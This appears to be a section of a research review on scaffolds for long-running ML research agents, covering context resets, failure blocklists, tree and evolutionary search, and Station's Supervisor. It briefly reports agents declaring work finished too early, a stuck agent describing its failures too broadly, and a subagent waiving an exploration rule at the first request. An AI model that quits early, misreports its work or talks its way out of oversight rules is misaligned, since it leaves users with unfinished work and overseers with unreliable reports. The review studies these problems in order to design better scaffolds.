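The comparison with research is limited because these results come from short chats with models that are now more than a year old, and a research agent usually gets its whole brief at the start. In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) blame the loss on ambiguous messages from the user, and report that having a second model work out what the user wants first reduces it considerably. If they are right, a clear brief removes much of the problem. There was also no loss on a translation task, where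 each message added sentences that the model could translate separately. In a smaller test of 30 scenarios, *Context Branching for LLM Conversations* (2025), isolating deliberately polluted context improved the responses by only 2.5% overall.

### Fresh contexts in long coding runs

Programmers were already running agents this way. *Loop Engineering* (2026) traces the practice to July 2025, when Geoffrey Huntley published the "Ralph Wiggum" technique, a one-line script that starts a coding agent with the same prompt over and over. Each round begins with an empty context, and only progress saved in files carries over.

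Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (November 2025) describes a more careful version for building software. One agent sets up a list of features, a progress file and a version history. Each later session reads the recorded progress before continuing the work. Notes from the AI Engineer conference (2026) explain that the team stored the feature list as JSON, a rigid data format, because its models were less likely to overwrite JSON than ordinary text. Without such files, agents repeated work from other sessions or declared the project finished too early.

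In a March 2026 post on harness design, an Anthropic engineer wrote that Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed "context anxiety" and began to wrap up its work as it approached what it took to be its context limit. This continued after compaction because enough of the old session remained. Context resets solved the problem but used more tokens, added delay and complicated the scaffold. The behavior had largely gone in Claude Opus 4.5, so the engineer dropped the resets and let one session run with automatic compaction. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* says the resets "had become dead weight".

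This engineer's account of one company's models is the closest thing to a comparison of resets with compaction on long runs, but it gives no success rates. It is about agents stopping early, and doesn't show whether a reset makes an agent more willing to change approach. It is still a good reason to retest a reset rule whenever the model changes.

*AgentBrew* (2026) reports results for a Ralph-style loop, in which a weak model retries a failed problem with a provisional note to help it. With the loop, the model solved 92.2% of one set of math problems and 91.3% of another, compared with 89.6% and 87.6% without it. Extra attempts alone could explain much of the gain. The more useful idea is to consider a note for the system's permanent memory only after it has helped the weak model succeed. Few notes could pass this check in a research run, where a single test can take hours.

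### Restarting against continuing

*Why Retrying Fails* (2026) models an agent that succeeds with probability 0.761 on its first attempt and 0.113 on each retry in the same context. In this model, the agent succeeds within three attempts 81% of the time if it keeps the same context, and 99% of the time if the scaffold clears the context before each attempt.

But the calculation assumes that a fresh attempt at a task the agent has just failed is as likely to succeed as a first attempt at an average task. The tasks an agent fails are usually harder, so task difficulty probably explains part of the drop to 0.113. If every fresh attempt had a 76% chance of success, five of them would leave fewer than one task in a thousand unsolved.

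*Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer* (2026) tested 20 tasks that had gone unsolved in five earlier attempts, giving the agent 60 model calls per task, twice as many as before. In one version, the scaffold could clear the context partway through while keeping the files, including any wrong edits, and it did so in 18 of the 20 runs. The version with resets solved no tasks and the ordinary version solved one, which is too few successes to show which version is better. The test does show that old conversation wasn't the main obstacle on these tasks.

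*Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) provides better evidence for restarting. At each step of failed runs, the researchers estimated the agent's chance of success if it continued and if it restarted with the remaining budget. In 30 runs they found a point, at step 7 on average, where restarting looked better. They restarted the agent eight times at each of these points, and it succeeded in 39% of the 240 new runs, compared with an estimated 26% for continuing.

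A supervisor watching a live run wouldn't know where those points are. In the same study, restarting every run at step 10 would have lowered the success rate by seven percentage points, because it would also have discarded runs that were going to succeed. *Continue or Restart?* (2026) cites another study of coding agents in which continuing beat starting from scratch when both had the same number of tokens.

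A new attempt can also inherit the old one's code without its conversation. *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (2026) stops coding runs that look likely to fail and starts again with a fresh budget. Its developers first considered passing on a written summary of the failed run, but found that long summaries tied the new attempt to the old one's faulty reasoning. Instead, they passed on the old code edits for the new agent to inspect, adopt or discard, which worked better than starting from nothing. A research agent could inherit its data-loading and scoring code in the same way, but inheriting the training script is riskier because it contains the approach that the supervisor wants the agent to reconsider.

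### Nineteen accidental resets

The shadow evaluations included an unplanned experiment on resets. OpenClaw's loop conflicted with the cryptographic signatures that Anthropic attaches to its models' reasoning, which crashed the session. The team changed the scaffold to open a new session after each crash and point the agent to its project files, with a short summary of the error. These resets happened 14 times in the TabPFN run, about once every ten hours, and five times in the Personas run, about once every 29 hours.

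Both papers failed in the same ways, and Kirgis and colleagues infer that the lost context made little difference. One could also infer that resets don't fix premature commitment, because 14 resets didn't lead the TabPFN agent back to exploration, but neither inference is strong.

Both runs had resets, so neither can be compared with a run on the same question without them. The two questions were different, and the bug may have occurred more often in one run because of something else about that run. Two rejected papers are also too coarse a measure to show a modest effect in either direction.

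The new sessions also didn't start with clean contexts, because each one read files in which the agent had recorded its conclusions. A session that opened on the third day would have found a project already committed to a negative result. Both agents had made their main choices within the first fourteen hours, so a later reset could only have helped if the agent reversed them. The accident therefore provides some evidence about resets that hand over the agent's own notes at arbitrary moments, but very little about a planned reset with notes that leave out the old conclusions.

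### What a list of failures does

A record of what failed is probably the most important thing to carry over, since an agent that can't see its old attempts tends to repeat them. *MLE Agents* (Li, Liang and Raj, 2026) describes a system at Meta that keeps such a record. Its agents improve the model that ranks the search suggestions users see before they type, and each experiment takes hours on 64 GPUs.

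The first version of the system put the entire experiment history into the context, and about a third of the edits it produced were malformed. It also failed eight times in a row at tuning the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the model's weights, until an engineer added optimizer tuning to a "What Didn't Work" blocklist and redirected the agent to the model's architecture. The second version replaced the full history with the current settings, recent wins and losses, guidance from engineers and the blocklist. Each blocklist entry gives a rejected direction and how much worse it made the score, such as 6.2% for one change to the optimizer.

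The share of experiments that the system accepted rose from 15.6% (10 of 64) to 29.6% (325 of 1,097), and malformed output fell from 33.8% to 0.8%. The higher acceptance rate can't be attributed to the blocklist, because the second version also had a different score to improve, ran about seven experiments at once and searched the literature for ideas before each round. Li and colleagues say that this isn't a controlled comparison.

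The acceptance rate is also a poor measure of how many ideas were good. The second version accepted a change if it beat a control run from the same round by at least 0.0005, a margin the team set from the average difference between past control runs. If that margin is the average size of the gap between two identical runs, and the gaps are normally distributed, a change with no effect would pass about 21% of the time. The system would reject a change with a real gain of exactly 0.0005 half the time and add it to the blocklist.

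A blocklist built from single noisy tests will contain some good ideas. The team drops old wins from the context but describes no such rule for old failures, even though the model kept changing after those tests. The agent still got stuck in one category of change, which the team says the list "mitigates but does not prevent."

The bird-song example shows how much the wording of a blocklist entry matters. After experiment 2, the entry might be "large pretrained network: 61.0%, worse than the small network". A fresh copy of the model that obeyed this entry would never run experiment 8. A better entry would be "large pretrained network, one run on a twentieth of the recordings, 0.2 GPU-hours, 61.0%; untested on the full data". It still prevents an exact repeat, and the next copy can also see from it what a fair test would require.

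A scaffold should treat exact repeats differently from whole research directions. It can safely refuse a job whose code, data and settings match an earlier one, unless the agent wants to measure noise. Gumaan uses a stricter method for tool calls, which prevents the model from writing the exact call that failed. A direction such as "optimizer tuning" covers thousands of possible experiments, so a failure there should lower its priority but still allow a retry under stated conditions.

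### When to reset, and when to start several attempts

The evidence supports a cautious procedure. No one has tested it as a whole on research runs.

1. **Leave a productive run alone.** If the agent is still setting new best scores by more than the noise, let the scaffold compact as usual. Have it reload the brief in full each time and store the complete log outside the context. Anthropic does this in its hosted agents, so that a model can look up the original events after a summary has dropped them.

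2. **Reset when the record looks like the problem.** Good signs are a measured plateau on which the proposals stay alike, a plan to pivot that the agent doesn't carry out, broken instructions, or an early wrap-up with most of the budget left. First check that the code really runs the method, because a fresh context won't fix a silent bug that remains in the files.

3. **Write down the facts first.** Save a version of the code and the best model. Then record the running jobs and how to find them, the budget left, the bugs already fixed, and a table of every experiment with its data, cost, score and number of repeats. The scaffold should build the table from its logs, since a stuck agent may describe its own failures too broadly. Keep untested ideas on a separate list.

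4. **Leave out the verdicts.** Remove sentences such as "no signal of this kind can work" from the notes, and keep the six results behind them. The new context can draw its own conclusion.

5. **Ask for ideas before showing the failures.** Give the fresh copy the brief, the data and the score to beat, and ask for five different approaches. Then show it the table so that it can drop real duplicates. This costs a few thousand tokens, and it reduces the chance that the old attempts will set the pattern for the new ones.

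6. **Judge the reset by the next few experiments.** If the fresh copy proposes the same kind of tweak again, the record wasn't the only cause, and another reset probably won't help.

Several independent attempts are the better choice when a reliable score can pick the winner and results vary widely between attempts. In the tests by Laban and colleagues, good and bad attempts at the same spread-out task differed by about 50 points. Each attempt also needs enough budget for one full-size test of a serious idea, so it's best to plan for this at the start, when there is the most budget to divide. Each should begin from a different direction, since copies given the same brief tend to converge.

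After experiment 6, the bird-song agent has only enough GPU-hours left for one full test of the large network. A reset uses no GPU time, so the supervisor should clear the context, give the restarted agent the table of six experiments with the amount of data in each, and save the GPU-hours for that test.

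## Building exploration into the run

After a reset, the model still decides what to do next and may propose the same tweak again. A scaffold can make part of that decision. Some scaffolds choose which version of the code the agent builds on and tell it to try something new when scores stall. Others prevent the agent from changing direction too soon.

### A tree of solutions

AIDE, the scaffold that kept GPT-5 refining its best attempt in Bhushan and colleagues' Kaggle runs, is the usual point of comparison for search methods. Jiang, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *AIDE*, describe how it stores every version of a solution in a tree and follows a fixed rule:

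1. Ask the model for several separate first solutions, each with a short plan and a complete program, and score them.
2. If a program crashes, ask the model to repair it, up to a set number of times.
3. Otherwise, take the working program with the best score and ask the model for exactly one change, such as a different optimizer.
4. Score the new version and attach it to the tree under the version it came from.
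5. Go back to step 2, and return the best-scoring version when the budget runs out.

Unlike an agent under a commit-or-discard rule, AIDE starts from several drafts and keeps all of them. But step 3 nearly always picks the top scorer, so the draft with the best first score gets almost all the later work. If the bird-song agent had drafted its large network on a twentieth of the recordings (61.0%) and its small network on all of them (70.0%), AIDE would have spent the rest of the budget on the small one.

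AIDE's tree search still helped early models. On MLE-bench, OpenAI's set of 75 past Kaggle contests, GPT-4o won a medal in 8.7% of contests with AIDE and 4.4% with OpenHands, a general coding scaffold.

### Does a cleverer search rule help?

Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025), in *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, separated the search rule from the *operators*, the procedures that have the model draft, repair or improve a solution. They combined different operators with three search rules:

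- *Greedy search* builds on the best solution so far.
- *Monte Carlo tree search* favors branches that have done well but gives neglected branches a bonus.
- *Evolutionary search* keeps a population of solutions, and changes and combines the better ones.

The best combination of search rule and operators raised the medal rate on the benchmark's 22-contest "lite" version from 39.6% to 47.7%, a gain of less than two contests. Toledo and colleagues concluded that performance depends on how the two work together. In *ScienceFlow*'s (2026) summary of their results, the more elaborate search rules added little when the agent used AIDE's operators.

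*FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) made a more controlled comparison of six agents on 18 research tasks. All six used the same model (GPT-5.4) and the same code editor. Each ran three times on every task, with 100 experiments per run. The score was the improvement over a baseline as a share of the measure's full range, so raising accuracy from 50% to 69% would score 0.19.

The best agent, a tree search called The AI Scientist-v2, averaged 0.193. Karpathy's autoresearch, a greedy loop with a commit-or-discard rule, averaged 0.192. AIDE ranked in the middle, and the Monte Carlo tree search agent ranked last.

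This weakens Safdar and Saadeldin's argument that the commit-or-discard rule was the main reason their agent narrowed its search. An agent can get good results with the rule, at least over 100 experiments. But Zou and colleagues found that greedy search did well where small changes often helped and stalled where most changes failed. They then built an agent that starts greedily and opens several branches when improvement stops. It beat all six others, but the team designed it after seeing where they had struggled, so it needs testing on new tasks.

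Runs that improved early and kept moving in a consistent direction tended to finish higher, but the number of distinct kinds of solution didn't significantly predict success. The consistency may be as much a result of success as a cause, since an agent that is doing well has good reason to keep its direction. *FML-bench* (2025), an earlier paper on the benchmark, used eight tasks and found that more varied exploration went with better results.

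The scaffold as a whole can still matter a lot. *MARS* (2026) reran AIDE with Gemini 3 Pro on what appear to be MLE-bench's 15 hardest contests, and AIDE won medals in 17.8% of them. MARS, which adds a budget-aware tree search and a memory of lessons from past attempts, reached 37.8% with the same model. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the search from that of the memory.

*Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* compared its own system, MLEvolver, with AIDE and the evolutionary OpenEvolve. MLEvolver won medals in 16 of the 22 lite contests, AIDE in 13 and OpenEvolve in 14. On a second benchmark, where the task is to speed up GPU code, AIDE's average speedup rose by only 0.8% between its 50th and 100th attempts, compared with 5.2% for OpenEvolve and 11.9% for MLEvolver. Always building on the best version, as AIDE does, seems to hurt results more as a run gets longer.

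### MLEvolve: changing course when scores stall

MLEvolve is a different system from MLEvolver, and the scaffold in which Yan and colleagues counted pivots on 58% of edits. Du, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *MLEvolve*, describe a search that explores widely at first and concentrates later:

1. The model drafts three solutions, which become separate branches, and can add a few more later.
2. The scaffold picks a branch to extend, using the average reward so far plus a bonus for neglect. An attempt earns −1 if it fails, 1 if it runs without improving the branch's best score, and 2 if it sets a new best for the branch.
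3. If a branch goes three attempts without a new best, the scaffold has the model review that branch's recent history before proposing a change. Later in the run, it also shows the model strong solutions from other branches.
4. If the best score overall hasn't improved for six attempts, the scaffold starts a new branch that combines ideas from several old ones.
5. From halfway through the run, the scaffold increasingly skips step 2 and picks one of the three best solutions. By 70% of the time limit, it does so four times out of five.

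In step 2, a branch's value is roughly

average reward + c × √(ln(N + 1) / n)

where n is the number of attempts on that branch and N the number on all of them. The constant c starts at 1.41 and later falls to 0.5.

Suppose branch A has had ten attempts with an average reward of 1.5, and branch B has had two with an average of 1.0. Early in the run, A's value is 2.22 and B's is 2.60, so B gets the next turn. Later in the run, with c down to 0.5, the values are 1.75 and 1.57, so A gets it. An approach that does poorly once or twice therefore gets another chance, but only while there is still time to use it.

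MLEvolve won medals in 65.3% of MLE-bench's 75 contests, using Gemini 3.1 Pro and 12 hours per contest. The closest rival, AIBuildAI, reached 63.1% with Claude Opus 4.6 and 24 hours. The rivals' figures come from other papers and a leaderboard, and most rivals used older or different models, so MLEvolve's lead may not be due to its search.

Du and colleagues' tests of MLEvolve with parts removed are better evidence, though the counts are small. On the 22 lite contests, the full system won 18 medals. Replacing its search with an ordinary tree search cut this to 15, and so did separately removing its memory of past attempts. In a second set of tests on nine contests chosen from all difficulty levels, the full system won six medals. It won three without the reviews of a branch's own history, the largest drop from removing any single part.

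The triggers can also miss a plateau, because any new best counts as an improvement, however small. On the bird-song plateau, experiment 4 gained 0.3 points, experiment 5 lost 0.1, and experiment 6 gained 0.1 over the previous best, so the count of failures would never have reached three. The gains would also have earned the full reward of 2 and made the branch look productive. Here too, a better trigger would count only gains larger than the noise.

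Stronger models may need less of this control. Du, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *MLExpert*, built a scaffold that stores the tree of experiments but lets the model choose which branch to extend. With this scaffold, GPT-5.6 Sol won 17 medals in the 22 lite contests, compared with 16 in Codex and MLEvolve's 18 with another model. They also trained a much smaller open model on Kaggle-style tasks, which raised its medal rate from 37.9% to 72.7%. This suggests that training can provide at least some of the judgment that a search rule supplies.

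### Station: holding agents to a direction

All these search rules depend on a score that the scaffold can read after every experiment, which open-ended research doesn't have. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (October 2026), Du and Chung instead aimed to stop agents from abandoning their directions early.

Station is a simulated research community of six agents. Three run on Gemini 3.1 Pro, two on Claude Opus 4.8 and one on GPT-5.5. Each agent chooses its own topic, asks a coding assistant to run experiments, exchanges messages with the others and publishes papers in a shared archive after automatic review. A run lasts 300 ticks, and every agent takes one turn per tick, with no internet access or human help. An agent stays for at most 150 ticks, and when it leaves, a new one running the same model replaces it.

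Du and Chung worried that without a score, agents would drift towards easy questions and then justify them as important. They added two mechanisms.

The *Supervisor* is a GPT agent that takes the role after publishing a paper and can no longer run experiments or publish. After its first 20 ticks, every other agent must send the Supervisor a proposal that explains why its direction matters and commits to it for at least 60 ticks. The Supervisor approves most proposals and checks in with most agents every ten ticks. If an agent reports bugs or negative results and asks to switch, the Supervisor has instructions to refuse unless the direction is "genuinely impossible to continue". The agent must instead investigate further, fix the bug or try another implementation. The Supervisor may not suggest directions. After 60 ticks, the agent can extend its commitment or submit a new proposal.

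The second mechanism, *Meta Reflection*, makes every agent stop every 50 ticks to reassess its work. For three turns, the scaffold switches the agent to GPT-5.5, whatever its usual model, and has it write as an outside expert reviewing the agent's record. The scaffold draws the questions at random from eleven sets. One set is about whether the agent gave up a method without tuning it or finding out why it failed. Another is about whether the agent keeps switching between directions or is stuck in one, and it has the agent write down a policy for when to pivot.

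Since 50 ticks is shorter than the 60-tick commitment, the first reflection can come while the agent still has to stay with its direction. The agent can then change how it pursues that direction. For example, one agent had been studying how a game-playing network keeps track of walls and corridors, which had little to do with the research question of whether the network plans ahead. After reflecting, it applied the same method to the boxes the network has to push, where planning matters.

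### What Station recovered

Du and Chung gave the agents the question and experimental materials from each of three recent conference papers but withheld the findings. They split each paper's findings into 10 to 12 items beforehand. An item counted only if Station's final report stated it and supported it with evidence. Each system ran three times on each question.

| Question | Station | Station without the two mechanisms | Codex with several agents | The AI Scientist-v2 |
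|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does a game-playing network plan ahead? | 75.8% | 57.9% | 6.1% | 6.1–19.2% |
| Do a language model's outputs have a simple underlying structure? | 70.4% | not run | 33.3% | 32.4–37.0% |
| How do recurrent networks store information over time? | 41.9% | not run | 6.7% | 0.0–11.1% |
| Average | 62.7% | not run | 15.4% | 14.4–20.6% |

GPT-5.5 did the grading. One of the planning paper's authors checked six reports without knowing which system had written them and agreed with GPT-5.5's grades on 64 of 66 items.

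We can't tell from the comparison with Codex how much enforced commitment helps, because Station differs from Codex in other ways too. Station mixes three model families, while the Codex agents all used GPT models. Station also has a shared archive, private notes that successors inherit, and a separate coding assistant. Du and Chung matched the time spent on experiments, but acknowledge that they can't say which of the other differences matters.

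The best evidence on the Supervisor and Meta Reflection is a test in which Du and Chung removed both, which covered one question and three runs. Recovery fell by 17.9 points, about a quarter of Station's lead over Codex on the planning question, so most of that lead must come from something else. Because the two mechanisms were removed together, either could be responsible for the drop.

The Codex runs also seem to have failed because of a problem that commitment to early choices would have made worse. Their records, like those of the AI Scientist runs, suggest that the agents chose unsuitable things to look for early on, which spoiled the later analyses. Running six agents from different starting points makes it more likely that at least one begins well.

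Agents stayed with their projects longer under the two mechanisms, for 67.0 ticks on average instead of 55.5. That is a modest change, given that the Supervisor enforced a 60-tick minimum. The average without it was already close to 60, so these agents weren't constantly jumping between topics. Du and Chung also report that 71.7% of 92 reflections led to experiments that deepened or checked the current direction, but they don't give the rate for ordinary ticks, when agents often do the same.

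Station had recovered 61.2% of the findings by tick 100, and the next 200 ticks added 1.5 points. By tick 100 it had used about as many output tokens on the planning question as the Codex runs did, so extra tokens don't explain the gap between them. If the commitment helped, it probably helped mainly during the agents' first projects.

There are two other reasons for caution about the planning question, the only one with the extra test. The paper came out in April 2025, so some of the models may have learned about it in training, although they did not produce most of its findings when simply asked for them. One author, Stephen Chung, is also apparently the same person who helped build Station.

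Commitment can also keep an agent on a poor topic. Du and Chung asked an author of the planning paper to rate 24 of the agents' proposals that went beyond the paper's own findings. Three-quarters scored 1 or 2 out of 5, mostly because they focused on minor details. An agent that commits to one of these weak proposals for 60 ticks spends at least 40% of its maximum lifetime on it. In Station, five other agents continue with other work in the meantime, but a single agent under the same rule could lose much of its run.

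### Force change or forbid it

| | Force more change | Forbid early change |
|---|---|---|
| Example | MLEvolve's triggers, Zou and colleagues' adaptive agent | Station's Supervisor |
| Error it suits | Persisting too long | Early abandonment |
| What it needs | A reliable score after each experiment | A gatekeeper that usually refuses |
| Main risk | Leaving an approach that needed more time | Staying with an approach that is wrong or trivial |

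The wrong rule can reinforce an agent's mistake. When Safdar and Saadeldin's agent was stuck on its low-rank block, a Supervisor under Station's rules would have refused a pivot and told it to try other implementations, which was already its mistake. A trigger that calls for a new approach after three failures would have encouraged the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study to switch approaches, which they already did too readily.

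The 48-hour exploration rule in that study barely constrained the Personas agent, because a subagent waived it at the first request. Station's Supervisor, by contrast, had instructions to reject almost every early request. If a plausible reason is enough to get a rule waived, the rule won't hold back a model that is good at giving reasons.

The two kinds of rule can work in sequence, although none of these studies tested this. The scaffold would first require one fair test of any approach the agent starts, and only then watch for a plateau. For the bird-song agent, it could prevent the agent from dropping a network before training it on all the recordings, then require a new method if three experiments in a row added less than one point in total. The first rule would have prevented the mistake after experiment 1. If the agent had started with the small network instead, the second rule would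 have taken effect when three tweaks had added 0.4 points. Defining the commitment by a test is better than defining it by a number of hours, because an agent can spend 60 ticks on tests that are all too small.

### Dividing 120 GPU-hours among eight approaches

When a supervisor knows the candidate approaches at the start, the scaffold can divide the budget among them on a schedule. *Successive halving*, a standard method for tuning settings, gives every candidate a small budget, drops the worse half, and doubles the budget for each survivor.

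An agent with 120 GPU-hours and eight approaches can give each approach 5 GPU-hours in the first round, the best four 10 more each, and the best two another 20 each. Each round uses 40 GPU-hours, and a finalist gets 35 in total. Running all eight for 35 GPU-hours each would take 280.

The scores below are invented. They show what each approach would reach if it continued that long.

| Approach | After 5 hours | After 15 hours | After 35 hours |
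|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 72 | 73 |
| B | 68 | 74 | 76 |
| C | 67 | 69 | 70 |
| D | 66 | 70 | 71 |
| E | 63 | 73 | 83 |
| F | 62 | 64 | 65 |
| G | 60 | 61 | 62 |
| H | 55 | 60 | 62 |

The first round keeps A, B, C and D. The second keeps A and B, and the agent finishes with B at 76. Approach E would have reached 83, but the schedule dropped it after five hours because it starts slowly, as a large network often does. Splitting the budget equally doesn't help either, because each approach would get 15 hours and the agent would choose B at 74, one point ahead of E.

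The first round is an underpowered test of any approach that needs more than five hours to show its value. Even if a good approach has an 80% chance of surviving each of the two cuts, it reaches the final round only 64% of the time.

There are two simple ways to protect E at the same total cost:

- **Test fewer approaches for longer.** The scaffold could pick four of the eight at random, give each 15 hours, and give the best two 30 more. E would be among the four half the time, and whenever it was, it would reach the final round and win. In the other half, the agent would never try it.
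- **Reserve a place.** The first round would keep the top three by score, A, B and C, and one other approach. If that is E, it qualifies on its own score in the second round and wins. The cost is dropping D, which would have reached only 71.

The second option needs a way to choose E, because a random pick from the five approaches would find it only one time in five. It's better to reserve the place for an approach that seems likely to improve late, such as one whose curve is still rising steeply at five hours or whose design is known to need more data. The scaffold should also keep the saved model and code of every approach it drops, so that the agent can resume one later without repeating its first five hours.

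### Bold attempts, forks and wider tools

Reserving budget for bold attempts is so far only a proposal, which Safdar and Saadeldin made after their agent retreated to small changes when a bold idea failed. The reservation-value rule supports trying long shots early, but an agent can't run one at full size if it has already spent its budget on small tests, as the GPT-5.6 agent in Kirgis and colleagues' study did with its model credit. The reserve should therefore cover at least one complete test. For the bird-song agent, that means ten of its 24 GPU-hours, and the scaffold would block any other use of them until the test had run. MLEvolve has a slightly similar rule that keeps a fifth of its late choices for wider exploration, but Du and colleagues don't report what happens when that share changes.

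Forks let an agent start again from an older version of the code and develop it alongside the current one. Safdar and Saadeldin also propose them but haven't tried them in their own loop. There is some evidence from tree searches, which already have forks. Greedy and tree search nearly tied in Zou and colleagues' study, which suggests that forks aren't always worth the resources they use. The success of their adaptive agent suggests opening forks when progress stops. Borrowing ideas between branches seems to matter less, since MLEvolve lost one medal out of six without it.

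The evidence for giving agents a wider range of tools is slightly better. Safdar and Saadeldin's run also used new instructions, so the effect of the tools can't be isolated. Du and colleagues removed only one resource, a short guide to suitable models for each type of task, and MLEvolve's medals on the nine contests fell from six to four. This test is cleaner but small, and it shows only that the guide helped, not that it made the agent change course more often.

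Listing example directions in the brief can also widen an agent's range of options without new software. In the last phase of Safdar and Saadeldin's run, the agent's proposals eventually included adaptations of all five example directions in its brief. Such a list is easy to add, but an agent that works through a supervisor's five ideas may never look for a sixth, so the brief should reserve some of the budget for an approach that isn't on the list.
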